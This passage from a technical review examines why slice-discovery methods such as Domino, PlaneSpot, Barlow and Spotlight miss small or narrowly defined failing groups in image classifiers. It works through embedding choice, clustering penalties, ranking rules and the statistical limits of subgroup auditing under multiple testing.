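The medical results are based on very few rare groups, 15 in chest X-rays and 10 in EEGs. In the rerun by Wang and colleagues, Domino's precision-at-10 on X-rays was 0.39 for rare groups, 0.58 for noisy-label groups and 0.60 for correlation groups. On EEGs the corresponding scores were 0.60, 0.90 and 0.55, so the correlation groups scored lowest there.

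### Rare groups that Domino could name

Domino also tries to describe each candidate in words. It averages the embeddings of the candidate's images, subtracts the class average, and ranks thousands of phrases by how well they match the difference. In the original study's photograph experiments, Eyuboglu and colleagues checked how often the group's correct name or a synonym ranked near the top.

| Correct name appears | Rare | Correlation | Noisy labels |
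|---|---|---|---|
| In the top ten | 57.4% | 55.4% | 48.7% |
| In first place | 34.7% | 41.0% | 39.0% |

Domino did best on rare groups by the top-ten measure, but worst on them when only the first phrase counts. The photographs included fewer than 200 rare groups, so each percentage for these groups has a margin of error of about 7 points, and none of these differences is clearly larger than chance would produce. Still, the results don't suggest that rarity made groups much harder to name.

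This is compatible with lower precision for rare groups, because a group can still be named correctly when more of its images are stray. If half of a candidate's images show vintage cars and the rest show assorted cars, the assorted ones will partly cancel out in the average, which may still lie closest to "vintage". The result also depends on which phrases are available. For ImageNet, the researchers built one phrase from each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. A subclass with a common one-word name is easy to match with such a list, but "elephants with people" would have no exact match. The naming test therefore shows little about groups that need several attributes to describe.

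### Separating rarity from specificity

Domino varies the size of its rare groups without changing how specifically they are defined, so "vintage cars" can make up 1 percent of the class or 10 percent. But in a trained model, a smaller group also has fewer training examples, which tends to make the failure more severe and so easier to detect. This can offset the difficulty caused by rarity itself. The simulated models avoid this problem, so they provide the best evidence from these experiments that rarity alone can make a group harder to find.

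The benchmark also contains correlation groups, such as "people with glasses and no necktie", which are more specific because they take two attributes to define, but are usually less rare. Eyuboglu and colleagues generally recovered these groups better than rare ones, which would be surprising if the number of attributes were the main obstacle. The comparison is weak because the two kinds of group also differ in why the model fails and, for photographs, in the dataset. The reruns don't settle the question either, since InfEmbed, MCSD and Domino all scored lower on correlation groups than on rare ones in at least one rerun.

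In COCO, adding an attribute to a group often makes the group smaller too, except in cases like "bicycles without a backpack". Plumb and colleagues drew their 60 more-specific blindspots from a list that included each pair of objects twice, once with the second object present and once with it absent, so about half of the 60 probably required an object to be absent. The published comparison combines these with the blindspots that required an object to be present.

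Scoring groups with an absent object separately from groups with a present object would help to distinguish the effect of specificity from that of rarity. If the methods also did worse on the large groups with an absent object, size could not be the whole explanation. If they did worse only on groups with a present object, rarity would be the more likely cause. The comparison would still need care, because an embedding may not register what a picture lacks, which could also make an absent object hard to detect.

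Neither set of experiments shows what happens when a group has only five or ten examples. For every pair of objects in COCO, Plumb and colleagues required at least 100 training photographs with the second object and at least 100 without it, because they expected larger blindspots to be easier to plant. Their test set was about two-thirds the size of the training set, so even the smallest two-object blindspot would have had roughly 67 test photographs. The rare groups in Domino's benchmark probably had dozens of examples too. Eyuboglu and colleagues used validation sets with tens of thousands of examples. In a set of 20,000 where half the examples belong to the class, a subclass making up 1 percent of the class has 100 examples.

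A limited search for later work found no study that varies specificity and rarity separately. Wang and colleagues ran their method on SpotCheck but reported averages over all the blindspots, with no breakdown by number of features. *CB-SLICE*, from 2026, also averages its scores over the true groups in each test.

Yu and colleagues measured how tightly groups of celebrity portraits cluster in an embedding, though they did not test discovery itself. They linked each image to its nearest neighbours and counted the links inside the group. To keep group size from affecting the result, they drew 150 images at a time from every group. The score was 0.13 for women, 0.35 for people with blond hair and 0.38 for women with blond hair. The group with two attributes was therefore more compact than either broader group, though only slightly more than people with blond hair. Adding an attribute does not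 necessarily scatter a group in the embedding, but a compact group can still lie inside a larger one, where a method may have trouble drawing a boundary around it.

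## Where the discovery procedure loses a small group

The scores from planted failures show how often a method misses a blindspot, but not which step failed. Researchers have learned more about this from ablations, which change one step and leave the others alone, and from examining the blindspots that methods missed. A method can lose a small group when it computes the embedding, reduces its dimensions, divides the space into groups, or ranks those groups for a person to read.

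### Whether the embedding separates the group

If the embedding does not separate a group from other examples, no later step can recover it. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the effect of the embedding by running Domino's clustering on several of them. For photographs, they compared the last-layer activations of the classifier under examination with embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and BiT, a large pretrained image network. On trained models, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 points in precision-at-10. The gap was much smaller for correlation groups. On chest X-rays, too, the classifier's activations did worst on rare and noisy-label groups but were competitive on correlation groups.

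The exception occurs because correlation failures depend on a feature the model represents. A model that detects neckties partly from the presence of eyeglasses must represent eyeglasses, so its embedding separates portraits with glasses from the others. A model trained on few vintage cars doesn't need to represent what makes a car vintage, because vintage and modern cars carry the same label. CLIP was trained on images paired with text about them, so it may encode "vintage" even if the classifier doesn't.

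On SpotCheck's synthetic images, by contrast, Domino did better with the classifier's own embedding than with CLIP. Plumb and colleagues suggest that CLIP is better suited to photographs, which resemble its training data, than to drawings of squares and circles.

The size of the planted failures probably matters as well. A larger gap in accuracy implies a larger separation in the classifier's own embedding, and the relation has an exact form. Take a blindspot $B$ and the remaining images $R$ with the same true label. Their accuracies $a_B$ and $a_R$ cannot differ by more than the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the shares that the two groups have in any region of the embedding space:

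$$|a_B - a_R| \le \mathrm{TV}(P_B, P_R).$$

In SpotCheck, the accuracy gap was nearly 100 points, so the distance between the two groups must be close to its maximum of 1, and they hardly overlap in the classifier's embedding. Domino's benchmark accepted models with an accuracy gap as small as 10 points, which only guarantees a distance of at least 0.1. Many groups in that benchmark may be nearly indistinguishable from the rest of their class in the classifier's embedding, in which case an external embedding would help more. Natural blindspots are seldom as severe as SpotCheck's, so they are probably more like those in Domino's benchmark.

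External embeddings also miss some attributes. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected CLIP to represent X-rays poorly, so they trained embeddings on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. The better of these reached a mean precision-at-10 of 0.77 with simulated models, compared with 0.70 for BiT. However, an embedding trained this way may not learn to represent an important attribute if radiologists seldom mention it in their reports.

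Better embeddings raised the scores in these experiments but did not remove the disadvantage of rare groups. Methods sometimes miss a group even when the classifier's own embedding contains it. Sohoni and colleagues reported that GEORGE needed an external embedding to find men with blond hair in a set of celebrity portraits. Yet the group was clearly visible when Plumb and colleagues made a two-dimensional plot of the embedding of a classifier trained on the same portraits. The same kind of plot did not reveal tiger cats without a close-up of the face, a blindspot that Barlow had found in ImageNet.

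### How many dimensions to keep

PlaneSpot compresses the classifier's embedding with scvis, a technique for drawing high-dimensional data in a few dimensions. Plumb and colleagues varied the technique and the number of dimensions on 50 more SpotCheck configurations.

| Technique | Dimensions kept | Discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| scvis | 2 | 0.85 |
| scvis | 4 | 0.86 |
| scvis | 8 | 0.66 |
| scvis | 16 | 0.53 |
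| t-SNE | 2 | 0.86 |
| Principal component analysis | 2 | 0.70 |

The standard errors are between 0.04 and 0.07, so the results for two and four dimensions are effectively equal. The drop at 16 is far too large to be due to chance. Sixteen dimensions can hold more information about an image than two, so the drop probably comes from how the clustering handles them.

One likely reason is that the classifier's confidence, which PlaneSpot adds as an extra coordinate, is one coordinate of three when scvis keeps two dimensions but only one of 17 when it keeps 16. Eyuboglu and colleagues had a similar problem when they attached each image's loss to its full embedding and clustered the result by standard methods. This often missed the failing groups, probably because the other dimensions outweighed the loss. On the 20 configurations used for tuning, PlaneSpot's discovery rate was 0.95 with the best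 weight for the confidence coordinate and 0.57 without the coordinate.

The choice of technique also affects small groups. Principal component analysis keeps the directions along which the data vary most. If a share $p$ of the images lies a distance $\delta$ from the rest along some direction, the separation adds

$$p(1-p)\,\delta^2$$

to the variance in that direction. For a group that makes up half of the data this is $0.25\,\delta^2$, and for a group of 1 percent it is about $0.01\,\delta^2$, or 25 times less. The analysis is therefore likely to discard a direction that separates only a small group. t-SNE and scvis try to keep neighbouring points together, which gives a small, tight group a better chance of surviving. Plumb and colleagues chose scvis partly because its original use was identifying types of cell, which can also mean finding small groups in high-dimensional data.

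On the COCO photographs, PlaneSpot's discovery rate was 0.48 with either scvis or t-SNE and 0.33 with principal component analysis. The comparison does not separate small blindspots from large ones, so it does not show whether the small ones account for the difference. Domino also uses principal component analysis when an embedding is large, but it keeps 128 dimensions, so it should lose much less information than a reduction to two dimensions.

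### What a mixture model gains from a small group

Domino's mixture model describes each image by its embedding $z_i$, its true label $y_i$ and the classifier's prediction $\hat y_i$. It adjusts 25 clusters to maximise the log-likelihood

$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{25} \pi_j \, \mathcal{N}(z_i; \mu_j, \Sigma_j)\; p_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\; \hat p_j(\hat y_i)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the share of the data in cluster $j$, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the cluster's Gaussian density at the image's embedding. The Gaussian has centre $\mu_j$ and spread $\Sigma_j$, and Domino lets the spread differ between dimensions. The terms $p_j$ and $\hat p_j$ are the shares of the cluster with a given label and a given prediction.

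The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with the embedding. Suppose the classifier gives an image the same prediction as 90 percent of the images in one cluster and 10 percent of those in another. With $\gamma = 1$, the prediction adds $\ln 9$, or 2.2, more units of log-likelihood for the first cluster than for the second. With $\gamma = 10$, the setting Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the difference is 22 units. An image loses half a unit for each dimension in which it lies one standard deviation from a cluster's centre, so the 22 units could offset a displacement of this size in 44 of the 128 dimensions.

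In Domino, a low $\gamma$ makes the clusters follow appearance, and a high $\gamma$ makes them follow the model's errors, possibly at the expense of coherence. Plumb and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ on SpotCheck and found discovery rates of 0.48 at $\gamma = 5$, 0.72 at 10, 0.70 at 15 and 0.60 at 20.

Raising $\gamma$ does not help separate blindspots within a class. A missed zebra and a missed elephant both have the true label "animal" and the prediction "not an animal", so only their embeddings distinguish them. A very high $\gamma$ may therefore make the model more likely to put them in one cluster.

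The sum over images puts small groups at a disadvantage. Suppose 100 of 20,000 images form a blindspot. Giving the blindspot its own cluster improves the fit by 5 units for each of its images, or 500 in total. Splitting a group of 5,000 ordinary images in two might improve the fit by only 0.2 units per image, but that comes to 1,000. A model with a fixed number of clusters therefore gains more from splitting the ordinary images, even if the classifier is equally accurate on both halves.

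Domino reduces this problem in two ways. Before fitting, it starts each cluster with examples mostly from one combination of true label and prediction. With two classes there are four combinations, so each one, including false negatives, gets at least six of the 25 clusters. After fitting, Domino returns only the clusters in which labels and predictions differ most, so a small group of errors does not have to be among the largest clusters to be returned. It still has to keep a cluster of its own during fitting.

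This seems to help with rare groups. In another ablation, Eyuboglu and colleagues gave every method the same embeddings and varied only how the groups were formed. On rare and noisy-label groups in photographs, Domino's mixture model had a mean precision-at-10 of 0.64, about twice that of the next-best method, GEORGE. The comparison included Spotlight, but d'Eon and colleagues write that its scores do not match their own experience. They suspect that the learning rates were too low. In their experiments they optimised each spotlight for 5,000 steps, while Eyuboglu and colleagues used 1,000.

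Domino's mixture model did worse on correlation groups than a baseline that ignores the embedding and sorts images only by their true label and prediction. When a strong correlation causes most of a model's errors of one kind, the baseline can find the group by collecting those errors. A rare group accounts for fewer of the errors, so a method has to separate that group's errors from the model's other mistakes.

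d’Eon and colleagues tested how well an ordinary mixture model, with no access to the classifier's errors, could pick out a small failing group. They took 3,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, each with six subclasses of 50 images. In each of 600 runs, they randomised the labels of one subclass, such as Maltese dogs, and searched the embedding of an existing classifier for it. They scored each result by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Spotlight typically scored around 0.7. The mixture model had 60 clusters to match the 60 subclasses, and some of the clusters it picked scored about as well, but many scored far lower. Its clusters varied greatly in size, with low precision in the small ones and low recall in the large ones.

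In this test, the researchers changed the labels after the classifier was trained, so the errors could not have altered its embedding. A search that uses errors directly therefore has an advantage over clustering that ignores them. GEORGE scored lowest because it clusters each labelled class separately, and the random labels had scattered the group across several classes.

### When an extra cluster is worth its cost

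PlaneSpot does not fix the number of clusters in advance. It chooses the number with the Bayesian Information Criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. For a model with $k$ parameters, $n$ images and likelihood $L$, the criterion is

$$\mathrm{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln L,$$

and lower values are better. Adding a cluster with $q$ parameters therefore lowers the criterion only if the log-likelihood rises by more than

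$$\frac{q}{2}\ln n.$$

PlaneSpot clusters points with three coordinates. A cluster that can have any orientation and stretch needs ten parameters: three for its centre, six for its shape and one for its weight. With 5,000 images, each extra such cluster must add at least $5 \ln 5000$, or about 43 units. If giving a blindspot its own cluster added one unit per image, PlaneSpot would not split off a blindspot with fewer than 43 images.

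These figures are only an illustration. Plumb and colleagues do not state what shapes PlaneSpot allows its clusters, and simpler shapes have fewer parameters.

| Shape of each cluster | Parameters | Gain needed with 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Any stretch and orientation | 10 | 43 |
| Stretched only along the coordinate axes | 7 | 30 |
| Round | 5 | 21 |

The gain per image from splitting off a group depends on how compact the group is and how far it lies from other images. This gain must offset the group's small weight in the mixture. Splitting 40 images off a cluster of 1,000 lowers the log-likelihood by about 168 units through the weights alone, or about 4 units for each of the 40. Splitting the cluster in half lowers it by only about 1.4 units for each image moved. A small group therefore has to be much more concentrated than its surroundings before splitting it off raises the log-likelihood.

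PlaneSpot found 88 percent of the blindspots in SpotCheck, so the gain per image was probably well above one unit for most of them. Because the classifier failed on almost all the images in these planted blindspots, the confidence coordinate must have separated those images sharply from the rest. Confidence would contribute much less in a natural blindspot where the classifier still gets most images right.

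Under this criterion, the number of images in a blindspot matters more than its share of the data. Doubling the dataset doubles the blindspot's size and total gain, but raises the gain required for a ten-parameter cluster by only 3.5 units.

The penalty may also help explain why PlaneSpot does worse with more dimensions. If clusters can take any shape, 16 dimensions plus confidence require 171 parameters per cluster, which raises the necessary gain from 43 units with two dimensions to 728. But the discovery rate did not fall when going from two dimensions to four, although this would roughly double the penalty. Extra coordinates can also increase the gain per image, so the penalty is at most part of the explanation.

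### Narrow groups in a decision tree

For each class, Barlow keeps the 20 features that have the most mutual information with the classifier's errors, meaning those that most reduce uncertainty about whether an image is misclassified. It then fits a decision tree that splits the images on one of these features at a time. It reports a path through the tree if the images at the end have an error rate well above average and account for more than a set share of all the errors.

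Selecting features in this way can discard the one that identifies a small group. Suppose a feature picks out 1 percent of a class, and the model's error rate is 50 percent on that group and 5 percent on the rest of the class. The feature's mutual information with the errors is about 0.012 bits. A feature that divides another class into halves with error rates of 10 and 2 percent has about 0.022 bits. If one class had many features of the second kind, they could fill the 20 places. The first feature would rank higher if the model failed on every member of the small group, because its mutual information would then be about 0.042 bits.

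Requiring a group to contain a minimum share of the errors can also exclude small groups. In the earlier purse example, a 5 percent threshold would remove the 1 percent of purses on which the model always failed, because that group would contain only about 3 percent of the errors. Singla and colleagues let the user set the threshold and acknowledge that it is hard to account for all failures because some may be very rare in a dataset.

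The tree is also limited to three questions so that people can understand the results, but this limits how specific a group it can isolate. In SpotCheck, a five-feature blindspot that requires a square has four other requirements. If the tree started with only the images that have squares, three perfect yes-or-no questions would leave a set in which only half of the images belonged to the blindspot. For a seven-feature blindspot, the share would be one in eight. Both are below the precision threshold of 0.8.

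Plumb and colleagues found that Barlow's discovery rate on the tuning configurations rose from 0.07 to 0.48 when they raised the limit from three questions to 11. A group defined by one attribute needs one question and a group defined by five may need five, so the number of attributes can matter even if the size of the group stays the same. Barlow's features are neuron activations, and one neuron can respond to several attributes at once, which may be why it discovered anything with three questions.

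Longer paths create another difficulty for narrow groups because each question divides the remaining images again, leaving very few examples for choosing the last questions in a deep tree. Even at its best depth, Barlow had the lowest discovery rate of the four methods, and Plumb and colleagues conclude that trees of this kind are not a promising way to form candidates.

### Merging blindspots that the embedding separates

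To see why the methods failed, Plumb and colleagues sorted the images from the SpotCheck blindspots that each method missed into four categories. An image was "not returned" if no candidate contained it. It was "found" if its candidate belonged to the right blindspot, but the method had not covered enough of that blindspot to count as discovering it. It was "merged" if its candidate consisted mostly of blindspot images but mixed several blindspots. It was "impure" if its candidate contained too many images that belonged to no blindspot. The table gives the average share of images in each category.

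| Method | Merged | Impure | Found | Not returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 57% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Barlow | 39% | 44% | 15% | 2% |
| Domino | 36% | 24% | 38% | 0% |
| Spotlight | 33% | 4% | 46% | 13% |

Merging accounts for between 33 and 57 percent of the images in missed blindspots. PlaneSpot has the highest share, but it also missed the fewest blindspots, so its figures are based on fewer cases. None of the images in its missed blindspots fall under "found", so it had not isolated even part of any blindspot it missed. Spotlight often isolated part of a blindspot but covered less than the required 80 percent.

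Either the embedding or the clustering could cause merging. Plumb and colleagues examined PlaneSpot's two-dimensional embedding in the ten configurations with the worst merging, where merged candidates contained at least half of the images from missed blindspots. In eight, they could easily see the blindspots as separate groups. Because PlaneSpot computes the two dimensions from the classifier's embedding, the blindspots must have been separable in that embedding too. They conclude that the clustering caused the merging.

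The inspection covered only PlaneSpot, and the researchers knew which blindspots they had planted. A person without that knowledge might not notice the same boundaries. But the inspection does show that the information was usually still present when PlaneSpot began clustering, so a better algorithm could have used it.

The results do not show whether merging affects narrow blindspots more than broad ones, because the table combines blindspots of every size. The mechanisms above suggest that it would. A method gains less from adding a cluster for a small blindspot, and when it merges a small blindspot with a larger one, the small one loses credit under the scoring rule.

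Photographs add complications that SpotCheck lacks. Plumb and colleagues plotted the embeddings of classifiers trained on COCO and ImageNet and looked for blindspots by eye. In one plot, black-and-white pictures of baseball teams formed a tiny cluster among the photographs with baseball gloves. In another, pictures of frisbees without dogs or people appeared as scattered outliers. The researchers expect tiny clusters to cause problems for linear models and decision trees, and outliers to cause problems for mixture models, which look for dense clouds of points.

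They also found a narrower failure inside one that other researchers had reported. According to the earlier work, an ImageNet classifier relied on people's hands to recognise tench, a kind of fish, which implied a blindspot for tench without people. In the embedding, tench in nets lay apart from tench under water. Plumb and colleagues collected 40 new images of each kind from the web, and the classifier recognised 39 of the tench in nets, 35 of those under water, and all 40 tench that people were holding. The samples are small, but they suggest that the broader description had combined a group that the classifier recognised well with one that it recognised less well.

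Dividing the data more finely would not solve the problem for every blindspot. In COCO, photographs of ties without people included a separate group of cats wearing ties. A method that splits these groups reports one broad blindspot as several candidates. SpotCheck's scoring allows for this, but a person reading the list has to recombine the candidates and may not realise that they belong together.

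### Choosing a minimum size

To define its region of high loss, Spotlight gives each image a weight that is highest at the centre of the region and falls to zero at its edge:

$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\, 0\right).$$

Here $x_i$ is the image's embedding, $\mu$ is the centre and $\tau$ controls how small the region is. With $\ell_i$ as the loss on image $i$, Spotlight chooses $\mu$ and $\tau$ to maximise the weighted average loss, subject to a minimum total weight $S$:

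$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\; \frac{\sum_i k_i \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i k_i \ge S.$$

Without the minimum, the region could shrink around the single image with the highest loss. After finding one region, Spotlight reduces the losses of the images in it and searches again.

d’Eon and colleagues tried several sizes on a classifier that predicts gender from photographs of faces. The average loss was 1.51 when the region contained 0.1 percent of the images, 0.70 at 2 percent and 0.56 at 10 percent. Across their tests, regions of about 0.1 percent were usually too selective for a person to see what the images had in common, while regions of about 10 percent were too inclusive to concentrate on errors. They settled on 2 percent for images and 5 percent for other data, where they had to describe the groups with summary statistics.

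A blindspot smaller than the minimum cannot fill the region. No image can have a weight above 1, so a blindspot of $n$ images can supply at most $n$ units of weight, and its share of the total is at most

$$\frac{n}{S}.$$

With 10,000 images and a minimum of 2 percent, $S$ is 200. A blindspot of 50 images could make up at most a quarter of the region, even if Spotlight centred the region perfectly on the blindspot.

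On SpotCheck's tuning configurations, Spotlight's average discovery rate was 0.49 with a minimum weight of 0.005, 0.88 with both 0.01 and 0.02, and 0.48 with 0.04. Plumb and colleagues found that the two middle settings discovered considerably different blindspots despite having the same average, depending on the number of features in each blindspot's definition.

The limit of $n/S$ partly explains this difference. Among images with squares, a seven-feature blindspot that requires a square makes up 1 in 64, or about 1.6 percent. With a minimum of 2 percent, it can supply at most 78 percent of the weight, just short of the 0.8 precision threshold. With a minimum of 1 percent, the limit does not prevent Spotlight from finding it. A corresponding five-feature blindspot makes up about 6 percent, so it fits either setting, but a smaller region covers less of it at a time. Spotlight may then need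 several regions to reach the required recall, and d’Eon and colleagues observed that successive regions tend to overlap.

Plumb and colleagues used a size setting of 0.01 for Spotlight in their main experiments, where it was the only method that did not do worse on narrower blindspots. That result depends partly on the setting, which they chose knowing the true blindspots. A user without that knowledge could run Spotlight at several sizes, as d'Eon and colleagues suggest, but would have more candidates to inspect. Plumb and colleagues think there may be no single setting that finds all of a model's blindspots if they differ in size or specificity.

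The two teams also disagree about whether a method should search only for errors. Spotlight failed to return 13 percent of the images in the blindspots it missed, while the other methods left out almost none, so Plumb and colleagues recommend dividing up the whole dataset. d'Eon and colleagues expect this to weaken methods in high-loss regions, because they also have to model everything else. The SpotCheck results give each side some support. Spotlight rarely returned impure candidates and still performed well on narrow blindspots, but PlaneSpot, which divides up all the images, discovered more blindspots overall.

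### Ranking the candidates

A method can isolate a small blindspot and still place it too low on the list for anyone to see. PlaneSpot scores each candidate by multiplying its error rate by its number of errors. For a candidate with $m$ images and an error rate of $r$, the score is

$$r \times rm = r^2 m.$$

If the classifier gets all 20 images in a small group wrong, the group scores 20. If it gets 30 percent of a group of 400 wrong, that group has 120 errors and scores 36, so it ranks higher. The smaller group would need 36 images to match that score, even though its error rate is already 100 percent.

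Barlow multiplies a group's error rate by its share of all the errors. Within one dataset, this ranks groups in the same order as PlaneSpot's score, because every group's share is calculated from the same total number of errors. Singla and colleagues chose this measure to find groups that have high error rates and account for many of the errors. That priority makes sense for improving average accuracy, but less sense if a small group is medically important.

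Domino ranks clusters by the difference between their labels and predictions, regardless of size. With two classes, it would give the group of 20 a score of 2 and the group of 400 a score of 0.6, so the smaller group would rank first. But a cluster of three unrelated mistakes of the same kind would also score 2.

Ranking probably had little effect on the discovery rates in SpotCheck and COCO, because each method could return ten candidates and no model had more than three planted blindspots. A real model may have many more failures, and a person may read only the first few candidates. PlaneSpot's ranking would then hide small blindspots that its clustering had found.

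## How many examples it takes to detect a small failing group

Better embeddings and clustering could recover some of the small groups that discovery methods now miss, but they cannot add examples to the test set. If a group makes up 1 in 1,000 inputs, a test set of 10,000 will contain about ten of its members, though it could contain 5 or 17 by chance. All the evidence that the model fails on the group has to come from those few examples.

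### What ten examples can show

Suppose a group makes up 0.1 percent of inputs, and a model gets 50 percent of that group wrong but only 5 percent of other inputs. The group's higher error rate raises the overall error rate by only 0.045 percentage points. An overall rate measured on 10,000 examples has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so this increase is too small to detect.

Someone who looked only at the group would see about five errors among its ten members, but the margin of error on that rate is about 31 points either way. Narrowing it to 10 points takes about 96 members, which requires a test set of about 96,000. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) describes earlier work in which ordinary sampling variation reversed conclusions about a model's fairness. Because the smaller group limits precision, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) measures the size of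 a two-group audit by the number of examples required from each group, not by the total.

Only patients who have a disease can be used to test whether a model misses it, so the number of useful examples can be even smaller than the group. If 5 percent of patients have the disease, about 60 percent of groups of ten will include no one who has it. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a large study of patient data, reported that small subpopulations and low event rates made its estimates imprecise and may have left it with too little statistical power, meaning too small a chance of detecting real differences.

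### How the number of groups grows

A discovery method does not know in advance which group to examine. If the data have $d$ two-valued attributes, such as tags that are either present or absent, the number of groups that $k$ of them can define is

$$2^k \binom{d}{k}.$$

With 40 binary attributes, there are 80 one-attribute groups, 3,120 two-attribute groups and 79,040 three-attribute groups. Allowing four attributes adds about 1.5 million more, and allowing any number gives about $10^{19}$ in total. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) lists this growth in the number of groups and the shortage of examples in some groups as separate obstacles to measuring bias.

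A group defined by several attributes can still have many examples if each attribute is common. In a test set of 10,000 images, three independent attributes that each apply to half the images would define a group of about 1,250. If each applied to only one image in ten, the group would have about ten members.

Checking single attributes first, and looking further only inside the groups that fail, can miss a failure entirely. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a classifier accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender. Acceptance rates are therefore equal in every single-attribute check, although the classifier rejects all black women and all white men.

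Real cases can resemble this. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) describes a lawsuit in which five Black women accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women specifically. The court refused to let them sue on behalf of that group, partly because the judge worried that protected classes would proliferate. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites follow-up experiments in which common fairness methods often satisfied the constraints for single attributes but substantially violated them for combinations of attributes.

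### What a search costs

The earlier group of ten has a true error rate of 50 percent, compared with 5 percent elsewhere. If someone names the group before seeing the results, three errors are enough to reject, at the 5 percent level, the hypothesis that its error rate is also 5 percent. A group with a 5 percent error rate would have three or more errors only 1.2 percent of the time, but two or more 8.6 percent of the time. At the true rate of 50 percent, the model makes at least three errors in ten about 95 percent of the time, so this test will usually detect the failure.

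The same standard does not work for a search because of the multiple testing problem. If all 79,040 three-attribute groups had ten members and an ordinary error rate of 5 percent, about 900 of them would show three or more errors by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of groups, which keeps the chance of one or more false alarms across the whole search at or below 5 percent. The table applies this correction to searches of different sizes for the same failing group of ten.

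| Groups searched | Number of groups | Errors needed out of ten | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, named in advance | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| All with one attribute | 80 | 5 | 62% |
| All with two attributes | 3,120 | 6 | 38% |
| All with three attributes | 79,040 | 7 | 17% |
| All with four attributes | 1,462,240 | 8 | 5% |

This calculation separates the effect of specificity from that of rarity, which the experiments with planted failures could not do. The group has ten members in every row, yet the chance of detecting it falls from 62 percent at one attribute to 5 percent at four. This happens because the search is broader, not because of how the group is defined. A search over all groups with up to three attributes needs seven errors in ten to detect any group of that size, even one defined by a single attribute. "Zebras" would be easier to detect than "elephants with people" because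 it has more members.

More data can offset the difficulty of searching many groups, and the amount needed grows slowly with the number of groups. If the failing group had 30 members instead of ten, a search over all three-attribute groups would need 11 errors and would again succeed about 95 percent of the time. Searching 79,040 groups instead of testing one therefore roughly triples the number of examples needed.

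The severity of the failure matters more. If the error rate inside the group were 15 percent instead of 50, reaching the same 95 percent would take about 100 members for a group named in advance and about 340 for one found by searching. For a group that makes up 1 in 1,000 examples, that means test sets of about 100,000 and 340,000. The failures planted in SpotCheck were nearly total, so they were much easier to establish statistically than a moderate natural failure in a group of the same size.

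Below a certain size, a failing group is impossible to detect even if the model fails on every member. With a general error rate of 5 percent, the chance of four errors in four examples is about 6 in a million, which is still too high to be statistically significant after correcting for 79,040 groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calls such boundaries resolution limits and calculates, for each group size, how extreme a model's decisions must be before they count as evidence.

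These calculations assume that the general error rate is known and that the examples are independent. Ten frames from one video would provide less evidence than ten separate photographs. A clustering method also has no fixed list of groups to count. It could have drawn its boundaries in a vast number of ways, so a user who sees ten candidate groups cannot correct for the search by dividing the significance threshold by ten.

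### Less strict corrections

The Bonferroni correction doesn't account for overlap between groups. "Elephants with people" and "elephants with people outdoors" share many images, so testing both is less likely to produce a false alarm than testing two unrelated groups. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, account for overlap with the bootstrap. They resample the test data many times, with replacement, and record the largest discrepancy across all the groups in each sample. The discrepancies of overlapping groups tend to rise and fall together, and the distribution of the largest discrepancies reflects that.

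An auditor can also tolerate some false alarms. Cherian and Candès argue that wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying it as safe, so they control the expected share of flags that are false. For this they use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ groups by p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the group had no real problem, and finds the largest $i$ for which

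$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i\,\alpha}{m},$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted share of false flags. It then flags the first $i$ groups.

If only one group in the list stands out, $i$ is 1 and the cutoff is the same as Bonferroni's. The procedure helps only when many groups fail, which can happen because of a single broad blindspot. Among the 79,040 three-attribute groups, 2,964 include the requirement "zebra present". If the model failed on zebras and all of these groups met the cutoff, the cutoff at $\alpha = 0.05$ would loosen enough that four errors in ten would be enough to flag any other group. The chance of detecting the small failing group would rise from 17 to 83 percent.

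But about 80 ordinary groups of ten would also have four or more errors by chance. The share of false flags would stay below 5 percent because nearly 3,000 of the flags concern zebras. A person who set the zebras aside would be left with the real narrow blindspot and about 80 false ones.

The proof that this procedure controls false flags requires each group's share of the population to stay above some fixed minimum as the dataset grows, and the target for comparison to be known in advance. It also requires that either the groups do not overlap or the outcome takes only two values, such as right or wrong. The guarantee holds in the limit of large samples, and Cherian and Candès expect it to hold under some violations of these conditions. When they tested the procedure on census data with 100 to 3,200 examples, the share of false flags stayed well below the permitted 10 percent.

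They also applied the procedure to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people and about 50 groups defined by race, sex and age. It flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 as having a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average. There were far fewer groups to check than in the examples above, and the records already included the attributes that defined them.

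*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) argues that testing the largest gap across many groups needs too many examples to be feasible. It proposes a criterion with a weaker guarantee, based on the tail of the distribution of gaps. With a sampling plan that draws examples by attribute, the number of examples this test needs does not depend on the number of groups. This result applies only to finite lists of groups.

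*Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) tests whether a model's predicted probabilities are badly wrong for some group, without identifying the group. This is more feasible with limited data and can show whether a fuller search is worthwhile, but fixing a blindspot still requires finding it.

### Confirming a candidate on new data

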